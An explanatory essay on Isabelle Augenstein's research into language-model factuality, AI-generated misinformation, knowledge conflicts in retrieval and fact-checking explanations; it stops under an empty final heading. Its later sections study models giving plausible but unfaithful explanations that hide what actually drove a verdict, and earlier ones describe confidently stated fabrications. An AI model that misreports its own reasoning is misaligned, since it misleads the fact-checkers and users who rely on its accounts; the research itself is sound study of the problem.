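# Isabelle Augenstein on the trustworthiness of language models and AI-generated misinformation

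## How fluent text misleads people, in Augenstein's account

Isabelle Augenstein is a professor of natural language understanding at the University of Copenhagen. She works on automated fact-checking, in which software finds claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, gives a verdict and may explain it. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, since September 2023 she has led ExplainYourself, a five-year project on explainable fact-checking with about 11 million Danish kroner from the European Research Council (ERC). In 2025 she received the Karen Spärck Jones Award for experimental research in natural language processing and information retrieval.

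Augenstein was concerned about false information before ChatGPT existed. In October 2022, the University of Copenhagen's *Healthy democracies are threatened by false information* (2022) reported her view that democracies need more and better fact-checking. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought a large language model (LLM) to the general public. An LLM is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and that people use to answer questions and write. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months.

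The fullest account of what this changed is a joint paper, Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, which described how such programs produce false text and how people might abuse them. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version, Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2024), *Factuality challenges in the era of large language models*, whose abstract gives more room to the help that models can offer fact-checkers. The paper has eighteen authors, and Augenstein comes first because they are listed alphabetically. The corresponding author is Tanmoy Chakraborty of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. Still, Augenstein has shown the paper's table of factuality problems in at least two of her own talks, Augenstein (2024), *Detecting Factual Errors of Large Language Models*, and Augenstein (2025), *Detecting Factual Errors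 of Language Models*, the second at the European Commission in Brussels. It is fair to treat the paper's diagnosis as one she endorses, though the wording belongs to all eighteen authors.

### How a model builds a sentence

A language model calculates how probable a sequence of words is. In the Brussels slides Augenstein starts with the words "I saw a" and asks for the most likely next word, then adds "cat" and asks again. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of such next-word probabilities, each of them conditional on the words that came before:

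P(I saw a cat) = P(I) × P(saw | I) × P(a | I saw) × P(cat | I saw a)

The vertical bar means "given". Augenstein then compares two sentences, "I saw a cat on a mat" and "I saw a cat outside my house". Their first four words are the same, so which sentence is more probable depends on the last three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1 to "on", "a" and "mat", each given the words before it, and 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 to "outside", "my" and "house". The products are 0.002 and 0.0002, so the first sentence is ten times as probable as the second.

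The program writes by using the same probabilities to extend a text. It takes the user's prompt, selects a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. In 1948, Claude Shannon described simple models of this kind, based on letter and word frequencies, whose output resembled English but meant nothing. Modern models train on far more text, and ChatGPT's developers also trained it to respond in conversation.

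Whether anybody saw a cat plays no part in the sum. Probable sentences are often true, since a good deal of the training text is accurate, and this is why the answers are useful at all. But a false sentence of a familiar shape can score as well as a true one, and it will read just as smoothly. (The technical causes of factual error go further than this.)

### False information and the work of checking it

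Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. Augenstein (2021), in *Evaluating Automatically Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, illustrated the difference with targeted campaigns to influence politics and the unintentional spread of false claims about public health. A chatbot's mistake is misinformation and remains so when a user passes it on in good faith, but it becomes disinformation when someone who knows it is false spreads it.

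In a talk abstract from before ChatGPT, Augenstein divides fact-checking into check-worthiness detection, evidence retrieval and veracity prediction, and adds a fourth step, generating an explanation. If a politician tells a crowd that she loves her country and that unemployment has doubled in four years, only the second statement is worth checking. The checker looks up the official figures, uses them to decide whether the claim is true, and writes down why. In the same abstract, Augenstein notes that researchers had no common understanding of how to frame these subtasks, partly because fact-checking is so complex.

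The first step matters most for what follows. Human fact-checkers cannot read everything, so they look for claims that are already spreading.

### The risk argument

People use language models in place of trusted sources that are hard to reach, such as physicians. Companies build the models into products that users have come to expect to be accurate, such as search engines. The models produce false statements, and people with bad intentions can use them too. The paper concludes from this that LLMs can mislead the public at scale. The whole argument appears in one sentence on a page of the paper that Augenstein reproduced in Brussels. The 2023 preprint has a looser version, in which the models could mislead the public "in novel ways".

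The evidence for substitution is largely medical. Augenstein and colleagues observe that a chatbot is easier for many people to consult than a doctor. They cite a study of 6,594 real chatbot conversations during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 30% of users asked about the disease by name, when chatbots were plainly unfit to handle a new and changing subject. They also cite an expert evaluation in which ChatGPT gave a definite answer about dialysis for lithium poisoning, although specialists do not fully agree on the matter. They concede that a chatbot could answer basic health questions well where the science is settled.

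The Brussels slides give a rough measure of how far substitution has gone in general. They list 5.2 billion visits for ChatGPT, 7 billion for Wikipedia and 139.9 billion for Google. The visit counts do not show why people used each site. In a tally of tweets about ChatGPT on the same slide, answering questions accounts for 19%, behind writing code at 25%.

Substituting a chatbot for another source also does harm only if the chatbot is worse than what the person would otherwise have used. A patient who faces a three-week wait for an appointment may otherwise have relied on a web forum or a relative instead of a physician. The paper does not compare the chatbot's error rate with that of the realistic alternative, which it would need to do to support the premise.

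The point about expectations is stronger because it rests on how the format has changed. A traditional search engine returns a list of links with visible sources for the user to compare, while a chatbot returns one answer. Augenstein and colleagues grant that search engines have at times amplified disinformation, but consider them more reliable than chatbots because users can see the sources. Generative search engines, which write an answer with references, only partly solve this problem. In the studies that the paper summarises, nearly half of the generated sentences had no citation, and about a quarter of the sentences with one were not supported by it. Those figures describe products from 2023, but people's habit of trusting search tools is not specific to those products.

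People have missed language models' errors even when they had reason to check. A lawyer submitted cases invented by ChatGPT to a court. Google's chatbot Bard made a false claim about the James Webb telescope and an exoplanet image, and the companion chatbot Replika suggested that Bill Gates was behind COVID-19. Incidents like these don't establish how often such errors happen.

According to the paper, a rumour on social media becomes visible as it spreads, and sooner or later a fact-checker notices it, but a conversation with a chatbot is private. Nobody else sees the false sentence, which may sit among a dozen true ones, so the first of the four fact-checking steps never begins. Some fact-checking organisations run WhatsApp tiplines where users can send in suspicious claims, but users have to be suspicious already to use them.

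### Confident tone, fluent style and the halo effect

Augenstein and colleagues list several reasons why the user would not be suspicious. Three of them are easy to confuse, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

A homeowner spends an evening asking a chatbot how heat pumps work and gets clear, correct explanations. She then asks when applications close for this year's heat-pump grant. The chatbot replies, "The deadline is 30 September. Once the municipality has approved your application, the payment normally arrives within six weeks." The scheme actually closed on 31 August.

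The answer sounds confident because it gives an exact date with no sign of doubt, such as a "probably" or advice to look at the municipality's website. Augenstein and colleagues write that such text makes chatbots look like "authoritative liars", and that conversational models tend to keep the tone even when their accuracy drops. A human clerk who was guessing would usually sound unsure, and listeners rely on that signal, which is missing here. The researchers attribute the problem to the models of the time having no inherent measure of factuality and no good way to express uncertainty, so developers fell back on hard-coded rules, which users could easily get around.

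Fluency is separate from confidence, and a text can have either without the other. The two sentences are fluent because they are grammatical and sensibly ordered, and the detail about the six weeks is the sort an official letter would contain. "It may be 30 September, though I have no current information" is fluent but not confident. Most readers would check "Grant is finish 30 September, sure, all people know", which is confident but not fluent. Chatbots also write in the first person and sometimes digress as people do, which, according to the paper, encourages users to treat them as people.

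The paper bases its claim that fluency affects belief on psychological research, which found the effect even "among intelligent people, despite contradictory knowledge, for claims from unreliable sources". In that field fluency means ease of processing, which repetition and clear print can increase, as can good prose. Applying this research to chatbots is plausible but still an inference, and the authors ask for more studies of how users perceive these programs. Others have stated the conclusion more firmly than the evidence allows. The University of Liverpool's *Generative AI and the challenge of misinformation* says that audiences are less likely to question polished AI output, and cites a study of AI-generated podcasts as support. That study found missing methodological details, misleading interpretations and invented definitions, but these faults in the summaries don't show how listeners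 reacted.

Fluent text does not always persuade readers. In an experiment that Augenstein and colleagues cite, participants read fact-checks from ChatGPT, and even accurate ones made no significant difference to how well they told true headlines from false. In some cases the fact-checks increased belief in false claims. Fluency may be more persuasive on a question where the reader has no prior opinion, such as a grant deadline, than on a political headline, where she already has one.

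The halo effect is a cognitive bias in the reader, who sees competence in one area and assumes it in others. Our homeowner had good reason to trust the chatbot on heat pumps, whose physics has been in textbooks for decades. But the grant deadline is local and recent, so her evening of correct answers gave her little evidence of how the chatbot would do on that question, and she had no way to tell the two kinds of question apart. The paper's own example is a user asking about COVID-19 when the chatbot's training data ends before 2019 and so contains nothing about it.

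Because the halo effect depends on good performance, it should grow as models improve. Users soon learn to be careful with a program that is wrong half the time, but if it is wrong only once in two hundred answers, they stop checking and are more likely to believe the remaining errors. Total harm may still fall, since there are fewer errors to believe. Whether it does is an empirical question that the 2023 paper could not have settled.

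### Accidental error and deliberate misuse

Nobody set out to deceive the homeowner. Augenstein and colleagues attribute such cases to unreliable, incomplete or missing training data and to hallucination, the term for false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. (They use the word with reservation because it encourages people to think of the program as human.) The other part of the problem is people who deliberately use models to produce false text.

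The paper describes four things such people can do. They can feed a target's earlier emails or posts into a prompt to get a message tailored to that person. They can train a model to imitate the style of a particular journalist, politician or fact-checker. They can run large numbers of fake profiles. They can also produce endless variants of one claim, which undermines fact-checking that focuses on claims that are already popular. If a campaign writes a thousand versions of a rumour and ten different people read each, ten thousand people have seen the rumour, but no single version looks popular enough to check.

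By 2023, researchers had already found a network of fake profiles on Twitter/X that used ChatGPT. The accounts replied to and reposted one another, which made fake news sources appear widely supported. State-of-the-art detection tools could not tell these accounts from legitimate ones. Fabricated news sites with AI-generated text had tens of thousands of followers. The paper also mentions image generators, whose output can support a false story or provide a face for a fake profile.

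Deliberate misinformation can also cause accidental errors. Fabricated articles end up on the web, developers collect the web as training data, and a later model may repeat the fabrication to somebody who asked in good faith. An accidental error like this goes to one person who asked for the truth, whereas a misinformation campaign has to find an audience that didn't ask for anything.

### The objection that the fears are overblown

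In *Misinformation reloaded?*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) respond to three common fears about generative AI: that it will produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to individuals. They argue that false content was never scarce. Demand limits its effect, and a fairly small group of people with strong prior leanings consumes most of it. They point out that forgers could already make convincing fakes but often did not bother, because a real photograph with a false caption works well enough. They also find little evidence that personalised messages persuade much better than ordinary ones, and the sender must still get the message to the right person.

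Simon made a similar argument about images in the Reuters Institute's *Will AI-generated images create a new crisis for fact-checkers?*. "The relationship between image and truth has always been unstable," he said, and he expected both individuals and news organisations to develop defences. Augenstein's own tone, as opposed to the joint paper's, is fairly close to his. In the 2022 University of Copenhagen article, she concluded that if people learn to approach information critically, "the future doesn't look bleak".

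The objection applies almost entirely to deliberate misuse. Its main argument is that people see little misinformation because few want it. But the homeowner wanted a correct date, went to some trouble to find one, and still got a wrong one. The objection therefore does little to weaken the risk argument as it applies to accidental errors.

The objection has real force against the fear of organised campaigns, since much of the paper's evidence about them concerns what people can produce, with relatively little on what anyone came to believe. The paper's best answer is its discussion of fake profiles. It reports that social media users are less likely to check a claim and more likely to share it when many others seem to have liked or shared it. A network of bots can therefore influence demand by faking other people's approval. This mechanism is possible, but its strength in practice depends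 on whether real people see the bots' activity.

In newer evidence on volume, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* that LinkedIn had blocked billions of automated comment attempts within a few months. That figure counts attempts LinkedIn stopped, and an automated comment may be true, even if tiresome. The Annenberg School for Communication describes an operation that used Anthropic's Claude to create fake personas and coordinate bots on Facebook and X. This confirms the paper's forecast about fake profiles, but only with regard to their production.

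Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence campaigns that used its models. In May 2024 it wrote that its services had not meaningfully increased the audiences of the campaigns it had disrupted by then. In August 2024 it described an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write long articles and short social media comments. Most of the social media posts that OpenAI identified drew few or no likes, shares or comments.

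Cheap text in bulk, which generative AI supplies most easily, found little audience in these cases, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would have predicted. A campaign might get further if it combined the model's output with older methods, such as a forged document or a by-line in an existing publication. Fluency could help there, since a forgery has to read like the real thing. However, likes and shares measure reach rather than belief. OpenAI is also reporting on its own product, and it can see only the operators who used it.

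Simon's expectation that people will adapt is harder to test. People could learn to recognise machine prose, but that may be getting harder. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports research led by Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in conversational podcasts and academic YouTube talks after its release. If people now talk a little more like ChatGPT, its vocabulary is a less reliable sign of AI text. Juzek, who supervised a student project with similar results, cautioned that proof is very hard to come by in this area. Recognising AI text may also not be enough, since the homeowner knew she was talking to a chatbot and still missed the deadline. Augenstein and colleagues suggest that checking whether a claim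 is true may matter more than finding out whether an AI wrote it.

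## Why language models get facts wrong and fall short as fact-checkers

In her talk at the European Commission on 25 November 2025, Augenstein asked on a slide, "Are we seeing the emergence of AGI?" and answered "NO". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. She summed up language models as "excellent at recitation, not at reasoning". She argued that they beat earlier systems on the field's standard tests, but that most of those tests were in their training data and scores drop sharply after small changes of wording. The models also do poorly at most types of reasoning and in languages with little written material. They make many factual errors, which Augenstein attributes to their lack of access to an external knowledge base.

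Her claim about facts has held up better than her claim about reasoning.

### Recitation and reasoning

A pupil who has memorised last year's exam paper and its answers will do well on it even if she doesn't understand the subject. A teacher who suspects this can change one condition in each question and see whether the pupil's answers change too.

In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which Augenstein cites, Yan, Xu and colleagues did much the same with language models. Seventeen annotators collected simple puzzles, mostly brain teasers and reasoning problems for children, and rewrote each one so that it looked almost identical but needed a different solution. In one original, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h and meet after about two hours and twenty minutes. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. OpenAI's o1, one of the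 strongest models of the time, got the altered version wrong.

Across 158 pairs of text puzzles, o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%, and the average drop across all the models was 52 percentage points. The models may have treated the changed word as a typing error and answered the question they thought the user meant, so the researchers added an instruction to take the wording literally because it contained no mistakes. With that instruction, o1's score on the altered puzzles rose to only 41%. The researchers had picked originals that leading models could already solve, which widens the gap somewhat but doesn't explain why the models did so badly on altered puzzles of primary-school difficulty.

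Models released up to early 2025 therefore gave Augenstein good evidence for her remark about recitation, but it was already too broad as a general claim about language models when she gave the talk. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each reached the gold-medal standard at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. The organisers set new problems every year, so the models could not simply recite the solutions.

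A program that can solve Olympiad problems might still get the example of the two cars wrong, because being able to reason does not mean doing so every time. The 2025 scores cannot show whether newer models reason consistently.

### Stored knowledge and supplied knowledge

Better reasoning does little to help with most everyday facts. Nobody can deduce the closing date of a municipal grant, for example; they have to look it up or remember it.

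A language model can draw such a fact from two sources. Parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Contextual knowledge is what the prompt contains, such as a document. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model can base its answer on them. Augenstein and colleagues recommended this in 2023, and it is the obvious remedy for the missing knowledge base. It works only if the search finds something useful and the model uses it.

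In the example of the homeowner who missed the deadline for her heat-pump grant, the training data might have included the municipality's notices from three earlier years, each with a different closing date. The model would then give some probability to all three dates, and its answer could vary from one attempt to the next. Researchers call this an intra-memory conflict. If the software also retrieves this year's notice, which gives 31 August, while the model's stored knowledge favours 30 September, the result is a context-memory conflict. The homeowner then gets the right date only if the model answers from the notice.

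In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham (2026) looked for where intra-memory conflicts occur inside four models. The conflicts often arose and ended in the final layers, the last steps before the model produces a word. Changing the model's internal workings affected real conflicts much less than artificial ones, and Pham found no single mechanism that handled them all, so a simple repair is unlikely. A grant that began in September 2026 funds Augenstein's work on an earlier stage of the problem, how susceptible models are to learning false information.

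### Facts that change are hard to correct

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested three small models to see whether a document still corrects a model that has stored several versions of a fact. Augenstein, the last of the six authors, presented the results in Brussels.

The researchers could not search the models' training data for contradictions, so they used the editing history of Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata, instead. They counted a fact as static if nobody had edited it on Wikidata and as temporal if it had more than one edit. Disputable facts came from articles on controversial subjects, where editors had reversed one another's changes. The dataset has 5,689 questions. The researchers asked the model each question first on its own and then with a Wikipedia passage, using two versions of the passage that gave different answers.

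The table gives the share of trials in which the model switched to the passage's answer. The figure in brackets is the share in which it repeated its old answer even though the passage contradicted it.

| Model | Static facts | Temporal facts | Disputable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% (6.2%) | 61.0% (9.4%) | 63.8% (9.4%) |
| Mistral | 70.5% (5.4%) | 51.6% (7.0%) | 62.5% (6.5%) |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% (6.9%) | 44.8% (7.5%) | 59.5% (7.4%) |

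The facts that most often need updating were therefore the hardest to update. The number of edits was a better predictor of this difficulty than the subject's popularity, which earlier systems had used to decide when to retrieve documents. How much a model's answers varied without a passage, a common measure of its uncertainty, barely predicted whether a passage would change them.

Augenstein concludes in her slides that facts of this kind require developers to retrain a model or edit it by hand. The results support a weaker conclusion, because a passage still changed the answer in roughly half of the trials on temporal facts, and the statistical model built on edits, popularity and uncertainty explained only 14% of the variation. Without a passage, Llama-2 answered 13% of the static questions and 10% of the temporal ones correctly, so in most trials the passage did not have to override a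 correct memory. Marjanović and colleagues also expected the effect to be smaller in larger models.

It is also not always good for a model to adopt the answer in a passage it is given. For static facts, one of the two passages contained a substitute answer, so a model that followed that passage replaced a correct answer with an error.

### What a search actually returns

Much of the earlier research on these conflicts used artificial documents, often a single sentence with one name swapped for another. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, again with Augenstein as last author, compared such documents with real search results in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024). They took 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed, searched for evidence with Google and Bing, and paid annotators to judge whether each passage supported or refuted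 the claim. The resulting dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 pairs of claims and passages.

About half of the passages in DRUID were inconclusive, whereas the artificial datasets always supplied enough evidence to decide. Conflicts with the model's memory were also less common in DRUID. Still, 58% of its supporting passages contradicted the answer that Llama 3.1 gave unaided, compared with 97% in CounterFact, a dataset built to provoke conflicts.

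The researchers measured how much a passage influenced a model by how the model's probabilities for three verdicts (true, false and insufficient evidence) changed. They divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, counted it as positive if it agreed with the passage and negative if it did not, and averaged the three results. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the model's probability for "false" rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which is half of the possible 0.8 increase. If "true" falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and "insufficient evidence" from 0.3 to 0.15, each has also moved half of the possible distance, so the score is 0.5.

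Artificial passages that refuted a claim often had negative scores, meaning they pushed the model away from the correct verdict. Real passages rarely did this. Supporting passages had less influence in the real data than in the artificial data. No single property of a passage, such as its length or its overlap with the claim, explained much about which passages a model used. Refuting evidence from fact-checking sites had more influence than other refuting evidence, perhaps because fact-checking articles address the claim directly.

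The study covers only two fairly small models, but it qualifies DYNAMICQA's findings. When a system checks real claims, its memorized knowledge will override contrary evidence less often than laboratory tests suggest, and the system will constantly encounter inconclusive evidence.

### A test of the remedies

Researchers have proposed many ways to make models use documents better. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), again with Augenstein as last author, compared seven of them on eleven models in *CUB*. The techniques included rewording the prompt, further training, and having the model assess the document and its own answer in separate steps, which they call the multi-agent method.

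The scoring rewards a model for using relevant pages and ignoring irrelevant ones, as one of their examples shows. Asked where the rock band the White Stripes originated, the model Qwen 7B answers "Detroit" from memory. The researchers then give it a relevant page stating that the band comes from Bristol. The model scores 1 if it now answers "Bristol" and 0 for anything else. Next they give it an irrelevant page, about a Japanese comic and Denmark, and it scores 1 only if it stays with "Detroit".

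Given the relevant page, Qwen 7B switched its answer to Bristol and scored 1. Given the irrelevant page, it answered "Michigan" and scored 0. But the White Stripes come from Detroit, Michigan, so the model got a point for a false answer and none for a true but vaguer one. The score measures whether a model uses the right source, assuming that a relevant page is more up to date than the model's memory. It does not measure factuality, the degree to which a model's statements agree with established facts.

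The results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, show why the choice of test matters. The first column uses CounterFact, and the others use Natural Questions, a more realistic set with Wikipedia pages. All figures are average scores out of 100.

| Technique | CounterFact, conflicting page | Natural Questions, page with correct answer | Natural Questions, conflicting page | Natural Questions, irrelevant page |
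|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| Reworded prompt | 95.6 | 80.7 | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| Multi-agent | 63.4 | 82.0 | 45.7 | 76.0 |

A better prompt seems to solve the problem almost completely on CounterFact, but on Natural Questions the same technique makes GPT-4.1 slightly worse at following a conflicting page. The multi-agent method helps the model ignore irrelevant pages but also makes it use relevant ones less. Hagström and colleagues found such trade-offs throughout. No technique did well with every type of page, and in practice nobody knows in advance which type the search will return.

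The test itself caused some of the errors. For 14% of the "irrelevant" pages in Natural Questions, most of the models switched to the correct answer after seeing the page, so those pages may have contained the answer. The researchers also supplied only one document at a time and left out models trained to reason at length before answering, so current systems may do better.

The most important result for fact-checking comes from the part of the benchmark based on DRUID. GPT-4.1 scored 97.5 when the evidence pointed to the correct verdict, but 47.0 on the conflicting cases, where the right response was often that the evidence was insufficient. Switching off selected components inside a version of Qwen 7B raised its score on the conflicting cases from 57 to 81, but cut its score on evidence with the correct verdict from 88 to 3.

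### Language models as fact-checkers

Even a correct verdict has to reach readers and change what they believe. The 2024 paper's table of factuality problems includes "increased belief in dubious headlines" and "decreased trust in true news". These entries very probably come from the experiment in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), because their wording closely matches its findings and Filippo Menczer is an author of both papers.

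DeVerna and colleagues showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by humans, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to open the ChatGPT fact-checks. The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe.

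Human fact-checks improved participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 18 points. The ChatGPT fact-checks that participants had to read lowered it by 4.5 points, though that difference could be due to chance. Yet ChatGPT had correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two.

ChatGPT did poorly on the true headlines. It confirmed only three, called four false and gave uncertain answers on thirteen, often with a remark that it had no information on whether the event had happened. The human fact-checks, by contrast, worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. A program that relies on its memory is poorly suited to doing this for news, because it may have stored nothing about the event.

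The researchers found the harmful effects when they sorted the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9. The first figure is based on only four headlines and the second on two, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. The first effect is to be expected if people take fact-checks seriously, but the second is more surprising and needs a larger test. Participants also knew when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, while those who saw the human fact-checks were told only that they would get fact-checking information, so the label may account for part of the difference between the two groups.

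DeVerna and colleagues also cite more favourable research. In tests on much larger sets of claims, ChatGPT showed great potential as a fact-checker, and in another study, models wrote better corrections of social media posts than people did. But high agreement with human verdicts can be misleading if most of the claims in a test are false, as they may well be when they come from fact-checkers' archives. In DeVerna and colleagues' own experiment, ChatGPT judged 90% of the false headlines correctly and 15% of the true ones. At those rates, it would score 52.5% on an even mix of true and false claims, but 82.5% on a set with nine false claims for every true one.

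Augenstein and colleagues suggest using the models more modestly, to transcribe debates, list claims worth checking, and find new versions of claims that a human has already checked. For the last task, the model only has to recognise that two sentences mean the same thing, because the human fact-checker has already assessed whether the claim is true.

### Measuring how often models guess

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and its successors answer far more factual questions correctly, but they may not be better at declining to answer when they would get a question wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

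A hallucination rate of 50% means that a model answers wrongly on half of the questions it doesn't get right, not that half of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 90 correctly, guesses wrongly on five and declines the other five. Its rate is 50%. A second model answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on six and declines the other 54, so its rate is 10%. The first model's rate is five times as high, but its answers are less likely to mislead a user, because only 5 of its 95 answers are wrong, compared with 6 of the second model's 46.

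For fact-checking, the rate matters most on new or obscure claims, where even a model with broad knowledge will often lack the answer. A low rate helps there, but a model that guesses less will also give more "unsure" responses. In the headline experiment, such responses were associated with more belief in false headlines, but two headlines are too few to show whether readers generally take "unsure" to mean "possibly true".

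## Faithful explanations and human judgement in fact-checking

Augenstein worked on explanations well before ChatGPT appeared. In January 2021 she submitted a higher doctoral thesis, "Towards Explainable Fact Checking", and her ERC project pursues the same aim. In September 2026 she began a four-year project called "Human-Centered Explainable Retrieval-Augmented LLMs", funded by the Independent Research Fund Denmark.

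In 2020, Augenstein and three co-authors published a method for generating explanations of fact-checking verdicts. By 2023, she and others were testing whether such explanations matched what the model had done. Since then, she has worked with Greta Warren, a postdoctoral researcher on the ERC project, on what people need from an explanation and what they do once they have one. Nearly all of this research is joint, so the views belong to all the authors.

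### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a fact-checker gives a system the claim "The council secretly spent twice its budget on the new tram line." The system answers "false" and explains that, according to the audit report, the line cost 410 million kroner against a budget of 400 million. The verdict is right and the reason is good. The fact-checker then deletes the word "secretly" and runs the claim again. The figures in the audit report haven't changed, but the system now answers "true".

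The first verdict therefore depended on the word "secretly". Perhaps most of the training claims containing it were false, and the system learned to treat it as a sign of falsehood. The system's explanation does not mention this. It is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but not faithful, because it does not reflect what led the system to its verdict. A faithful explanation would have been "false, because the claim contains the word 'secretly'", which would have persuaded nobody but would have shown the fact-checker what was wrong with the system.

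The figures in the explanation were accurate, but that did not affect its faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Oana-Maria Camburu in which faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model's decision-making, whatever the merits of the argument. An unfaithful explanation of a correct verdict does not harm the reader of that fact-check, but it does harm later, when the fact-checker trusts the system with a claim on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

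### Testing explanations for faithfulness

Researchers usually cannot observe a model's reasons directly. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) explains that they therefore tend to change the input and see how this affects the prediction. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, including Augenstein as last author, devised two tests of this kind in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023).

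For the first test, they took models that give both an answer and a written explanation, and inserted a word or short phrase into the input. If the answer changed but none of the inserted words appeared in the new explanation, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

In one task, the model had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", which is sensible, since the suit was black. But the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", with no mention of blue.

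To find words that would change the answer, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs and trained a second model to propose insertions. In the worst case, a set of common-sense questions, the two methods together changed the answer for 67% of the questions. In 88% of those cases the explanation left out the inserted words, so the test detected an unfaithful explanation for 59% of all the questions. Across three datasets and four ways of building the model, that share ranged from 31% to 59%.

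The second test turns the explanation into a new input. If the stated reasons were enough to produce the answer, the model should give the same answer when given only those reasons. In one task, the model had to pick the sentence that defies common sense. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", it correctly picked the second and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When this explanation replaced the giraffe sentence, the model picked the explanation as the sentence that defied common sense.

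This happened with 23% to 40% of the items in that task. In the task about contradicting sentences, the researchers found such failures in 8% to 10% of the items, but they could construct a new input for fewer than half of them. The rules for constructing inputs rely on explanations that follow set patterns such as "X is the same as Y", and the researchers could not write such rules for the third dataset.

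None of these percentages is the share of a model's explanations that are unfaithful, because the researchers tried several insertions on each item and more attempts would have found more failures. A model can also pass the first test without being faithful, for instance by repeating the whole input in its explanation. Conversely, an explanation that omits the inserted word may still describe another factor that contributed to the answer. Some insertions made little sense, such as "a semi-formal drummer". The models were small even for 2023, and none of the tasks was fact-checking.

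*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that existing tests show whether a model is consistent when its input changes, not whether its explanation describes how it reached the answer. The paper proposes altering the model's internal values instead and measuring the effect. The criticism is fair, but it casts more doubt on a passed test than on a failed one. If one added word reverses a verdict and the explanation doesn't mention that word, the explanation has left out something a fact-checker would want to know. Researchers still use the random-word version of the test, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

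### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Researchers judge explanations by their faithfulness, but professional fact-checkers may care more about other things. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents for about an hour each in June and July 2024.

The amount of explanation the fact-checkers wanted depended on the step. Most had little interest in how tools that find claims worth checking worked, because a poor suggestion does little harm. When a tool retrieved evidence, they wanted to know which sources it had searched and why it had rated a document relevant. They also preferred primary sources such as court records and official statistics, whereas automated systems mostly draw on news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks. They wanted the most detail about verdicts, including the exact passage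 or video frame that had led to the result.

Confidence scores did not meet this need. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish fact-checker said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical. But he said it would be "amazing" if a tool could show the reason for its uncertainty, for example that a report's author had often had papers retracted.

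All ten stressed that readers should be able to repeat a fact-check. Some avoided paid tools because their readers could not use them. But they disagreed about faithfulness. Some would accept an explanation that was easy to pass on to readers even if it did not describe how the tool actually worked. An American journalist worried that such a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

The fact-checkers' own articles are not entirely faithful either. They said that their research is chaotic, but that their articles leave out the dead ends and present a tidy path to the verdict. This is acceptable because readers can follow the links and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An automated explanation could meet the same standard. For the tram claim, a link to the audit report would be enough to confirm the verdict, however much the word "secretly" had influenced the tool. But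 to decide whether to rely on the tool for the next hundred claims without repeating the work each time, a fact-checker needs to know how it reaches its verdicts.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the participants' experience of chatbots dates from 2024. The study is more useful as a list of requirements, and Augenstein's group has tried to build a tool that meets one of them.

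### Saying where the evidence conflicts

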